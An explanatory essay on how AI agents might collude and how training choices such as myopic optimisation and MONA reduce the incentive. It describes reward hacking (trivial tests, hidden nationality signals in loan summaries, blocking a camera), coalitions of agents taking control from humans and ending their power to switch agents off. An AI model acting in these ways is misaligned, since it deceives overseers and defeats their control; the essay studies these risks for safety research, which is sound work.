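In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. They gave each of eight programs, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, a signal about its opponent. Transparency was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, from 0 to 1. Each program also had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for instance, it cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least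 80% to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. In the simulations, programs that earned more became more common.

With that caution level and signals about how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the transparency needed fell to 0.14, or to 0.07 with signals based on similarity of code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The simulations help with the question the folk theorem leaves open, because populations moved away from mutual defection once transparency was high enough, even though it remained an equilibrium. The sharpness of the threshold is less certain because it depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation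 still appeared at high transparency, but not at a single clear threshold. The agents are also tiny programs, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

Knowledge of an opponent is provably useless if each player can swap its program for one that acts differently without changing what the other player observes. If players don't randomise, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, testing an opponent doesn't help if it can tell a test from the real encounter, because it can behave well in every test and still betray the other agent in the real encounter. Two agents built from the same model may therefore have an advantage over strangers, if they can learn something from their common origin about each other's behaviour that neither can fake.

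### Which routes need patience

Agents need patience to cooperate through repeated play, and the cookie game shows how much. They also need some patience to make commitments if committing takes a separate step. When δ = 0, an agent gains nothing from giving something up today in order to steal safely tomorrow, or from altering its own beliefs or sending a signal now to influence a later round.

CliqueBot and FairBot need no patience once they are running, because they act on what they read in the present round. But something must have selected them. A player that already had a FairBot's cooperation and then chose its own action separately would defect. FairBot is the better choice only when the player compares whole programs and considers how the opponent responds to each. So even an agent that cares only about the present step might collude if the process that produced it favoured policies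 for their effect on other agents. Christiano's reply concerns what ordinary training methods select for, and it relies on a mathematical guarantee about regret. The joint-simulation result is another reason for caution about relying on impatience alone to prevent collusion, because in that setting a chance of being simulated replaces any interest in the future.

### The terms of the bargain

Christiano expects that if the two parts of a system could talk and agree on a pair of policies, the result would be roughly Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a result that makes this more precise. He considers two parties, such as two countries, that jointly build a machine to act for them. If the machine can choose at random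 between policies, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. When they share the same beliefs, this is the expected value of

w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

for some w between 0 and 1. Their bargaining power and the details of the situation determine w.

The formula has no term for anyone else. Suppose one agent manages a valley's power supply, another manages its farms, and people live on the valley floor. Each agent has its own long-term goal, and the scores below show how well each option serves each party.

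| Option | Power agent | Farm agent | Villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley dry | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Flood it, mainly for power | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Flood it, mainly for irrigation | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Flood it and share the water | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Whatever the power agent's weight, w, leaving the valley dry scores 2 and sharing the water scores 7. When w is above 2/3, the agents flood the valley mainly for power, and when it is below 1/3, mainly for irrigation. In between, they share the water. The agents' goals do conflict, and the designer can favor one agent by changing the weights, but the agents flood the valley at every value of w. The villagers would keep their homes only if their own score were included in the sum. If the two agents split the remaining weight equally, the villagers would need more than a third of the total.

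Christiano's one exception is that combining goal-directed agents might be appropriate if the designer's own values are some combination of theirs, for example because at least one agent shares them. Suppose the farm agent is replaced by one that scores the options as the villagers do. Leaving the valley dry now scores 2w + 10(1 − w), and flooding it for power scores 9w. The valley stays dry as long as w is below about 0.59, so the villagers' agent needs at least 41% of the weight. Christiano thinks it would be hard to predict which combination the agents will optimise. He is particularly wary of letting goal-directed agents influence the design of the system they belong to, which would presumably let them change their bargaining power.

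An agent with the right values could start with a favourable weight and still lose its influence by being worse at forecasting. Critch shows that when two parties have different beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy has to judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the machine observes. Suppose the power agent and the villagers' agent start with equal weights. The power agent thinks the chance of heavy rain this year is 80%, and the villagers' agent thinks it is 40%. If the rain comes, the weights change in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, which gives the power agent 2/3. That is above 0.59, so the agents flood a valley that they would have left dry the year before. The villagers' agent had good reason to accept these terms, because it expected a dry year, which would have reduced the power agent's weight to 1/4.

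Agents may also fail to agree on any bargain. Barasz and colleagues list an open problem in which three agents that can read each other's code must divide a fixed prize, and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. Any two can gain by cutting out the third and taking its share, but the third can then make one of them a better offer. With many agents, the weighted sum describes a deal that all of them might prefer to no deal, but not how they would settle on one.

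### Whether there is anything to share

All of this assumes that the agents have something to gain from a deal. In the cookie game they do, because each gets 1 if they tolerate each other and 0 if they both guard. But agents with long-term goals might each want all the resources, and then any gain for one may seem to be a loss for the other. Commenters on one of Drexler's posts about collusion disagreed about this.

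Suppose control of the universe is worth 1 to each of two agents and anything else is worth 0. If either agent wins, their payoffs add up to 1. But if they destroy each other, or humans switch both of them off while they fight, both get 0. The game is therefore not constant-sum, meaning that the agents are not just dividing a fixed total. Each would prefer a coin flip for the universe, worth 1/2 to each of them, to certain ruin, and would accept any chance of winning, however small, over that outcome.

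Both agents prefer the coin flip to ruin unless each dislikes the other's success as much as it values its own. In that case, each agent gets 1 if it wins, −1 if the other wins, and 0 if neither does, so a coin flip is worth 0 on average, the same as ruin. Two agents might have such goals if one wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, but not if they merely wanted different things. An agent may also care less about each additional share of resources than about the one before. If its utility is the square root of its share, half the universe is worth about 0.71 to it and a coin flip for the whole only 0.5, so two such agents would rather divide the universe than gamble for it.

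The main reply was that mutual ruin is very unlikely. If one side nearly always ends up in control, the game is close to constant-sum, and any coalition will last only until one member is strong enough to overpower the rest. But even in a game that is close to constant-sum, agents can gain by avoiding a fight, though the gain may be small. Suppose two evenly matched agents value control at 1 and losing at 0, and a fight has a 1% chance of destroying both. Each expects 0.495 from fighting and 0.5 from a coin flip. The coin flip also saves the resources that fighting would use up.

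The second half is the stronger objection, because it concerns whether a deal would hold. In the repeated cookie game, an agent keeps a deal because the other agent can punish it in later rounds if it doesn't. An agent that can eliminate its partner doesn't face that threat, so no discount factor is high enough to make it do so. Such agents would need binding commitments or some way to verify each other's future behaviour. Without either, the coalition would probably be temporary. But a temporary coalition might be enough to take control away from people, who would gain little from a conflict that began after that.

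The same commenter argued that if coalitions are temporary, they could just as well include humans. From an AI's point of view people are one more party with different goals, so one AI might side with them against another. He also expected some agents to be partly aligned with human values, each with different errors, and thought that a compromise could cancel some of the errors. For example, one agent wants to keep people alive and increase their pleasure, while another wants to keep them alive and reduce it. If h stands for keeping people alive and x for increasing their pleasure, an equal compromise gives

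½(h + x) + ½(h − x) = h

The agents keep people alive and leave their pleasure alone. This works because h appears in both goals, unlike in the valley example, where it appeared in neither.

Yudkowsky imagines twenty entities that are much smarter than people and would all be better off cooperating with one another. He thinks they could cooperate because they can model each other's reasoning, but he doubts that humans could join in, because humans couldn't model the entities' reasoning well enough. He adds that people who could do so wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several AIs, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one that they knew would cooperate. Humans might still have something to offer while they can switch the agents off or supply them with resources. Such a deal depends on humans keeping this power, and the agents would have a common interest in ending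 it.

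## Why an agent that optimises only the next payoff has less reason to collude

In the repeated cookie game, agents benefit from tolerating each other's thefts only if their discount factor is at least 1/2. Christiano has two arguments for worrying much less about agents with a discount factor of 0. One is about how such agents would have to plan collusion, and the other is about what a standard training method selects for.

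### One agent for every decision

An agent that cares only about its next payoff makes Monday's decision for Monday's payoff and gains nothing from what happens on Tuesday. Christiano concludes in his Arbital post that each decision in effect belongs to a separate agent, and that these tiny agents would have to collude with one another to carry out a complex plan, because each can do very little alone.

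Suppose two patient agents agree to tolerate thefts for 100 days. Each recovers on later days what it gives up by not interfering today. Between agents with δ = 0, the same agreement has 200 parties, one for each agent on each day. Each party would have to give up a point by letting a theft through, and only its successors would benefit. No one could punish a betrayal either, because a party that betrayed the others on Tuesday would already have collected its payoff by Wednesday.

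Optimising only the next payoff rules out collusion that depends on waiting for a later one. Christiano adds that the agents shouldn't contain goal-directed drives, since such a drive could lead an agent whose official objective is short-term to follow a longer plan, for instance by manipulating the agent's internal state to constrain what it does later.

He says only that the argument "superficially" appears to eliminate these strategies. Agents could still collude within a single step if they are programs that read each other's code, or copies that expect each other to choose alike. On copies, Christiano replies that developers influence how their systems make decisions, and can pick a decision theory (a rule for choosing between actions) that is easy to analyse. This assumes that developers can tell which rule their training method has produced.

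### What a training step adjusts

The second argument starts from an open theoretical question. If developers optimise one variable for some purpose and that variable affects another, the second will tend to be optimised for the same purpose. Christiano asks what happens in a large system where many variables are optimised for one score and many for a different one. People who worry about collusion expect that the remaining variables would generally be optimised for a mixture of the two scores, but they might not be.

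He reduces the question to a small case. One part of the system is a function f that takes an input B and produces an output A = f(B). Developers train f to make a loss ℓ(A, B) small. For an agent in the cookie game, B is what the other agent does that day, A is the agent's own choice, and the loss is the negative of the day's points. B may depend on f, for example because the other agent remembers what f did yesterday. Training clearly puts pressure on A to make the loss small. Collusion becomes a danger if training also puts pressure on B, so that f learns to act in ways that produce favourable inputs, such as a partner that tolerates its thefts.

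Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the standard method for training neural networks. Christiano describes one step of it roughly as follows:

1. Take the current f and obtain an input B.
2. For each small change to f, which gives a slightly different function f′, work out the loss that f′ would have had on the same B.
3. Choose the f′ that minimises ℓ(f′(B), B) + d(f, f′), where d is a penalty that grows with the distance from f.
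4. Replace f with f′, and start again with a new input.

Real software estimates the best direction from slopes and doesn't try every change, but this makes no difference to the argument.

Suppose that f has a single adjustable number p, the probability of interfering with a theft, and that p is now 0.2. The other agent steals a cookie. Interfering would earn 1 point, so the expected loss is −p. With a penalty of 5(p′ − p)², the step looks for the p′ that minimises

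−p′ + 5(p′ − 0.2)²

and finds 0.3. The agent will therefore interfere more often in future. The other agent might retaliate by stopping f's own thefts from tomorrow onwards, but the calculation doesn't include this. It compares 0.2 with 0.3 on a theft that has already happened. A small change to f can affect the loss through A, with B held fixed, and it can also affect the loss by changing B. SGD uses only the effect through A. Tomorrow's B may be worse because of today's change, and tomorrow's step will take that B as given too.

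*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a model would accept a larger error now in exchange for smaller errors later. The model had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each was 0. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Models trained with ordinary SGD almost never made this trade.

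The result depends on which systems the training signal adjusts. Christiano imagines a self-driving car in which the control system's payoff depends on the vision system's output. It would be very bad if the vision system began to distort its picture of the road to raise the control system's score. If developers train the vision system only to match labelled images, no training step adjusts it for the control system's benefit. But if they train both systems together on the control system's score, SGD will also adjust the vision system to raise that score, and may well produce the distortion.

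### A bound on regret

For convex problems, there is also a guarantee about the whole course of training. Let fᵢ be the function in round i and Bᵢ the input it receives. Then for any fixed alternative f′,

Σℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(T)

where T is the number of rounds and R(T) grows more slowly than T. The learner's regret is the gap between its total loss and that of the best fixed alternative, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives a bound for gradient descent of (3/2)GD√T. D is the greatest distance between two permitted settings of f, and G is a limit on how steep the loss can be. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound is only ten times as large.

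The inputs Bᵢ are the same on both sides of the inequality, so the alternative f′ faces the thefts that actually occurred, even if the other agent would have behaved differently towards it. Christiano concludes that f will stop a theft if it can, even if this leaves it in a worse position afterwards.

Suppose the other agent steals on 40 days out of 100. A policy of always interfering would earn 40 points more than a policy of never interfering, since interfering on the other 60 days loses no points. An agent that kept a pact to tolerate the thefts would therefore have a regret of at least 40, so a learner whose regret must stay well below 40 can't keep the pact.

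Hedge, a simple algorithm that Hazan analyses, shows how the pact breaks down. It gives each of the two policies a weight of 1 and picks one at random each day, in proportion to the weights. After every theft it multiplies the weight of "never interfere" by e^(−η), where η sets the speed of learning. When losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are N policies, Hazan's theorem limits the expected regret to

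ηT + (ln N)/η

The best choice of η makes this bound 2√(T ln N), which is about 17 for 100 rounds and two policies. Hedge does better than the bound in this example. It lets through the first theft half the time, the 20th about 17% of the time and the 40th about 4% of the time, for a total of about 8 thefts. The other agent gains 8 points from those thefts and loses 64 on the rest.

Over 10,000 days the bound is about 167, whereas the learner would lose 4,000 points under a pact with the same rate of theft. But a bound of 17 over 100 days does not rule out an agreement that covers only ten thefts. The guarantee limits how much an agent can collude, and the limit is tight only over many rounds.

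### When the problem isn't convex

A problem is convex if the loss at any point between two settings is never higher than the straight line between their losses. The loss surface is then shaped like a bowl, or at least has no separate valleys, so a learner that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. SGD can settle where every small change makes the network worse, even though a very different setting would be better. A network might therefore go on tolerating thefts because learning to interfere would take more than a small change, and the regret bound wouldn't apply.

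Christiano regards this difficulty as separate from collusion, and assumes either that the problem is convex or that the developers manage to optimise anyway. This is reasonable, because a network that is stuck hasn't been selected for keeping a pact, and each step of SGD still holds B fixed. He also thinks that if developers ran SGD for a very long time on a very flexible model, they would encounter individual "genes" inside it that distort the loss surface around them in ways that help them survive, but he sets this aside as a long discussion. He worries more that training on non-convex problems could produce agents with goals of their own, which the guarantee for SGD would not cover.

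### What the other agent would have done

The guarantee compares f with an alternative but ignores how others would have reacted to that alternative. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that standard regret therefore loses much of its meaning when an opponent can adapt. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with the result it would have got by choosing one action throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted to that action.

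The best behaviour under one measure can be the opposite of the best behaviour under the other. Suppose an agent faces a grim-trigger partner for 100 days. Once betrayed, this partner guards the cookies forever.

| What the agent does | Points earned | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steals and tolerates every day | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Betrays on day 1, then guards | 2 | −1 | 98 |

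Given its partner's actual moves, the tolerant agent could have earned 200 points by stealing and interfering every day, so its standard regret is 100. The guard has no standard regret because its partner stopped stealing, which left the guard nothing more to gain. Standard regret is the wrong measure for an agent trying to earn the most points, since it is lower for the policy that earns 2 points than for the one that earns 100. But this ranking is useful to a designer who wants to protect the cookies.

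Designers can lose this advantage by accident if they add up an agent's score over several moves. Arora and his co-authors show that a learner can achieve low policy regret against opponents with short memories if it repeats each action for a block of rounds and learns only from the block's average. Suppose the partner copies the agent's last move and each block lasts ten days. Stealing and tolerating for a whole block earns at least 7 points, even if the partner begins the block by guarding, while guarding earns at most 1. A learner that receives only these averages will come to favour the pact, although it optimises only the current block's payoff.

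In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that no method achieves low policy regret against every possible opponent, and that a learner sometimes can't have low regret of both kinds. They also show that this conflict disappears when both players use low-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing the opponent's last few moves has little effect on what the algorithm does next. Two such agents can't punish each other sharply, so neither would have gained much by being tolerant. The conflict arises when a simple learner faces an agent that reacts quickly or plans ahead.

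### High prices without a sacrifice

Pricing software that learns with low regret can take part in what looks a lot like collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues study two sellers who each choose a price between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller gets the whole market, so competition should push the price almost to 0. In one case, the first seller uses any learning algorithm with low regret, while the second ignores its rival and picks a random price each day, with all prices between 0 and 1 equally likely.

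If the learner charges p, it wins the market with probability about 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. It therefore settles on the best price, 1/2, and earns 1/4 a day. The random seller wins whenever its price is below 1/2, and earns about 1/8. Buyers pay 3/8 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find numerically that buyers pay about 0.74 on average under the most profitable fixed distribution of random prices. Neither seller threatens the other. If the learner uses a somewhat stronger kind of low-regret algorithm, the two algorithms are in equilibrium, so neither seller can gain much by switching algorithms.

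This doesn't contradict Christiano's guarantee, because the learner never sacrifices anything by charging 1/2, which is its best price given its rival's prices. The cookie game is different because an agent that sees a theft earns more that day by stopping it, whatever else the other agent does. In the pricing game, the best price depends on what the rival does, so a rival can make a high price the best one.

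Christiano allows for this when he says that other optimisers can influence f by influencing B or ℓ. He adds that the same is true of any software and that optimising f doesn't cause the problem. He is right about where the pressure comes from, but that doesn't help a designer who relies on f as a check.

The random seller gives up immediate profit. Against a learner that charges 1/2, it could charge slightly less every day and earn almost 1/2, four times what it earns by pricing at random, but the learner would then learn to lower its price. This route therefore still depends on the seller, or whoever chose its policy, caring about later days.

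Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use common low-regret algorithms such as Hedge or gradient descent. These algorithms rarely choose an action that has done clearly worse than another so far. However, the proven upper bound on the number of rounds this takes is very large. It contains the factor k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices, and for 20 prices that factor is about 10⁷⁸. Real sellers might reach competitive prices much sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

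Low regret on both sides doesn't always prevent collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example in which both sellers have vanishing ordinary regret and still charge high prices. This can't happen if both have vanishing swap regret, which measures, for each price a seller charged, how much more it would have earned by charging some other price every time it charged that one. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), algorithms can easily meet this stricter standard, and an outsider can check it from data. Christiano's guarantee concerns ordinary regret, which is enough for the cookie game because interfering is never the worse choice there. A designer whose agents play something more like the pricing game should ask for low swap regret from all of them.

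### Learning from experience

Christiano's analysis covers SGD. He notes that temporal-difference learning might behave differently, though at face value he sees no additional reason to worry about it. A temporal-difference algorithm such as Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth. After each reward, it adjusts the relevant estimate towards that reward plus the discounted value of what it expects next. When the discount factor δ is 0, its estimate for an action is a running average of the rewards that came with it.

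Krueger and colleagues tested such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma that each agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 away from the next. An agent with δ = 0, which values only the present reward, should therefore defect every time. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it, learned to defect. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

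The agent favoured cooperation because of how it averaged its rewards, not because of foresight. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when cooperating earned 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when defecting earned −1/2. By averaging these rewards, it credited cooperation with a benefit that came from its previous action, which it couldn't observe. If it could have kept separate estimates for each previous action, it would have found that defecting earned 1/2 more in both cases.

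The resulting agent acts as if it reasoned that, if it cooperates now, it probably cooperated last time and can therefore expect a better reward. This is close to the reasoning about copies that Christiano hopes to avoid by choosing a suitable decision theory. Here, the agent's decision theory came from the way the learner averaged its experience, without anyone choosing it.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a similar result in pricing. Simple Q-learners that kept no record of past play reached competitive prices when they learned what every price would have earned, but high prices when they learned only about the price they had charged. SGD, as Christiano describes it, has the fuller feedback because it computes the loss for every small change to f, while an agent that learns by trying actions in the world often lacks it.

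### Selecting between agents

Even when each agent learns only from its present reward, developers may select agents by their later results. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although each still had δ = 0. More frequent replacement made this more common. Without changing the rewards, the selection process favoured learners that were now earning more because they had cooperated earlier.

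Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the learner that took its place got the benefit of its cooperation. In most of the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, but cooperation remained at up to 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. The method didn't work well in a simulation of a news recommender, where systems could improve their accuracy by changing their users.

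Suppose one program reviews code that another program writes. If developers check each verdict independently and give the reviewer a point for every real flaw it reports, then reporting a flaw is its best choice whatever the writer does. A reviewer with low regret can't overlook many flaws, even if the writer plans months ahead and would return the favour. If the developers instead give the reviewer a point whenever the writer accepts a comment, the payoff is just as immediate, but a patient writer can accept only trivial comments, and the reviewer will learn to make those. Even a reviewer scored on real flaws could become lenient if the developers trained several and kept whichever one helped its writer finish the most projects in a quarter.

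## Training that rewards each step by itself

An agent that optimises only its next reward has little reason to keep a pact, but it also has little reason to lay groundwork on a long task. In *MONA*, published in January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to train such an agent and still get useful work from it over many steps. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to optimise only one step ahead, while an overseer scores each step partly for how much it seems likely to help later. Christiano's approval-directed agent had a similar aim, and MONA turns that idea into an algorithm developers can run.

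MONA is meant to address reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward although the designers wouldn't want it if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters users because people rate flattery highly is hacking its reward in a single step. A multi-step hack takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. Developers usually notice a hack and then change the reward, but this stops working once the agent's plans are too strange or complicated for people to follow. MONA is designed for that situation and doesn't require the overseer to recognise the hack.

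Christiano treats each decision of a short-sighted agent as if a separate agent made it. On that view, a multi-step hack is a small case of collusion, in which an earlier decision helps a later one score higher than it should.

### The two objectives

At step i the agent observes a situation sᵢ, takes an action aᵢ and receives a reward r(sᵢ, aᵢ). The episode ends at step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose action at each step maximises

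r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[δr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + δ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + δ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)]

where E is an average over the ways the episode might continue and δ is the discount factor. A policy trained with MONA should instead maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula includes no later rewards, so δ is effectively 0.

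Both methods can produce an agent that prepares for the future, but the foresight comes from different sources, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post about the paper, also titled *MONA*. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, if an odd early move leads to a high reward fifty steps later, training reinforces the move whether or not anyone understands the connection. Under MONA, training reinforces the move only if the overseer thought it was a good idea. She can, for instance, ask the agent to explain itself or pay people to research the likely consequences, but she has to judge the action without using what actually happened after it.

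One of the paper's experiments shows how the two objectives can favor different behavior. A language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for the tests, depending on whether they are valid and correct, and up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Suppose that careful tests earn 0.09 and the program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and the program passes them all. Without discounting, ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests, because they lead to a total reward of 1.08 rather than 0.79. MONA reinforces the careful tests, because it counts only the 0.09 or 0.08 earned for the tests themselves.

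### What the agent has a reason to control

An agent has a control incentive over some part of the world if it could score higher by controlling that part directly. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that part of the world, to something that counts towards the agent's score.

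According to the theorem, a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the state that the action immediately produces, the action's immediate reward and its approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the episode. The proof is short because later rewards aren't part of the objective that the action is optimised for, so no path through a later state or reward leads to that objective.

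This removes the reason for collusion in the repeated cookie game. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action, because approval is part of the score. The theorem also concerns the training objective. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will never attempt one.

### Easy tests and careful tests

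For the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems and held back 500 for evaluation. The model already solved such problems well, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds and used the same rewards for both methods.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. This earned a high measured reward, but ordinary agents did badly on the high-quality tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agents earned a lower measured reward and did better on those tests. Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced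 it.

The reason the MONA agents wrote good tests is less clear. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead contributors, about this, pointing out that if the first step rewards only correctness, trivial tests should score as well as thorough ones. Lindner thought the language model that rated the tests probably favoured thorough ones slightly, although it hadn't been instructed to. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So MONA removes the agent's reason to prefer easy tests, but any preference for thorough ones has to come from the rater's approval or from habits the model already had.

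### Two steps of a loan decision

In the second experiment, a model reads a loan application and writes a summary, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality predicts it every time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a second model penalised any mention of it in the summary. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that goes by cash flow can average at most

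0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

In five runs of each method, MONA agents got close to this limit and ordinary agents exceeded it, although neither kind mentioned nationality. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. This made the ordinary agents' results much worse but hardly affected the MONA agents' results. The ordinary agents had learned to pass on information in the first step that they were supposed to leave out, and to use it in the second.

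A mistake in one experiment suggests that the penalty didn't cause the agent to use nationality without mentioning it. The researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still used it without mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

To check whether the two steps depended on each other, the researchers gave the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent. Later the agent did much better, so it must have learned something in the second step about how to read the summaries from the first. But this comparison can't isolate coordination, because the MONA agents also beat the copy, by about half of their reward, after learning to make better decisions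 from neutral summaries. The test with changed nationalities is stronger evidence of coordination.

### Boxes and a camera

The third experiment uses a toy world in which longer plans are easy to study. An agent on a small grid can push two boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it records one going in. Each box earns 1 point, and the agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera with a box. Every step subtracts 0.01 points. The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, twice the maximum length of an episode, so an agent that looks far enough ahead always earns more reward by blocking the camera if it has time to push in both boxes.

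The approval came from a policy that had learned to push in a single box. An action scored well if it left that policy in a good position, and blocking the camera didn't. Farquhar and colleagues then varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize, from 1 to 50. With one step, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent began doing it.

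Random errors in the approval made the agent less competent at a horizon of one step, but a somewhat longer horizon compensated for them without leading to cheating. Lindner told Filan that this surprised him. He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. A human overseer's mistakes would follow a pattern, and one that happened to favour preparations for cheating would be much worse.

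To test whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering that it could block the camera, the researchers started with a policy that always blocked it. MONA removed this behavior about as fast as it had taught the task from scratch.

### An auction between two agents

In the first three experiments, a single agent coordinated with itself. In a fourth, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had its own limit price. The winner's reward was its limit minus what it paid, and each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions.

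Suppose the limits are 10 and 8. If both agents bid up to their limits, the one with the higher limit wins, pays about 8 and earns about 2. If the other agent stands aside, the winner pays almost nothing and earns nearly 10. If the limits are then swapped for a second auction, each agent earns nearly 10 in total by taking turns, but only about 2 by competing. An agent that learns from one auction at a time gains nothing by standing aside, so MONA agents should compete, while ordinary agents should learn to take turns.

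The MONA agents competed. The ordinary agents often explored ways to coordinate, and their rewards rose when they did, but they too ended up bidding to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training set-up, in which both agents were learning at once over long episodes, and they report the result as inconclusive. So the experiments don't show that MONA prevents collusion between separate agents, because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion either in the one environment built to compare the two methods on this.

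### When a frozen copy supplies the approval

An overseer's forecasts take a lot of work and are sometimes wrong. An alternative is to let another model finish the task and use the result as the approval for the first step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan decisions. A copy of the model that was no longer being trained read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the agent received the reward for that decision as its approval.

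This arrangement removes any reason for the agent to cooperate with its later self, since the frozen copy takes the second step. But the agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to take nationality into account. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application, the copy's decision also changed.

The agent optimized only its present score throughout, so for the purposes of the cookie game its discount factor was 0. The frozen copy had no stake in the outcome and couldn't adapt. Only the agent had to adapt, because its score depended on what the copy did next and the copy reacted predictably. In terms of Theorem 3.1, the approval now depended on a later decision, so a path led through that decision to the score. A code reviewer that earns points when the writer accepts its comments has the same weakness.

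The paper ranks ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | She may misjudge it |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a high reward without revealing how the agent would get it |
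| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulation | The agent can steer her towards a result she wouldn't want |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary training |

The frozen copy belongs in the fourth row. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases.

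Filan points out that more knowledge doesn't always make an overseer safer. An overseer who can't see that an action will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve of it, and one who sees both the reward and the trick behind it will disapprove. The danger comes when she can predict that the action will succeed but can't see how. Filan imagines an agent that sets up a company which will clearly make money, though nobody can say how. Lindner agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way, but struggled to think of cases where a person would. Filan's company seems to be such a case, since people often approve of a business plan, a contractor or a piece of software because of its results, without knowing much about its methods.

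### Approval from a trained classifier

For a long task, developers would probably have to train a model to predict what the overseer would approve of. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath 2026), an independent researcher tested this on the box-pushing task. Heath first used data released by the DeepMind team to confirm the original contrast between neural networks trained in the two ways. Ordinary agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while MONA agents never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This confirms the published analysis, but Heath didn't independently repeat the training behind these figures.

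For the new part, the approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether the agent would go on to behave as intended and the other to predict whether it would cheat. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent trained on it never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

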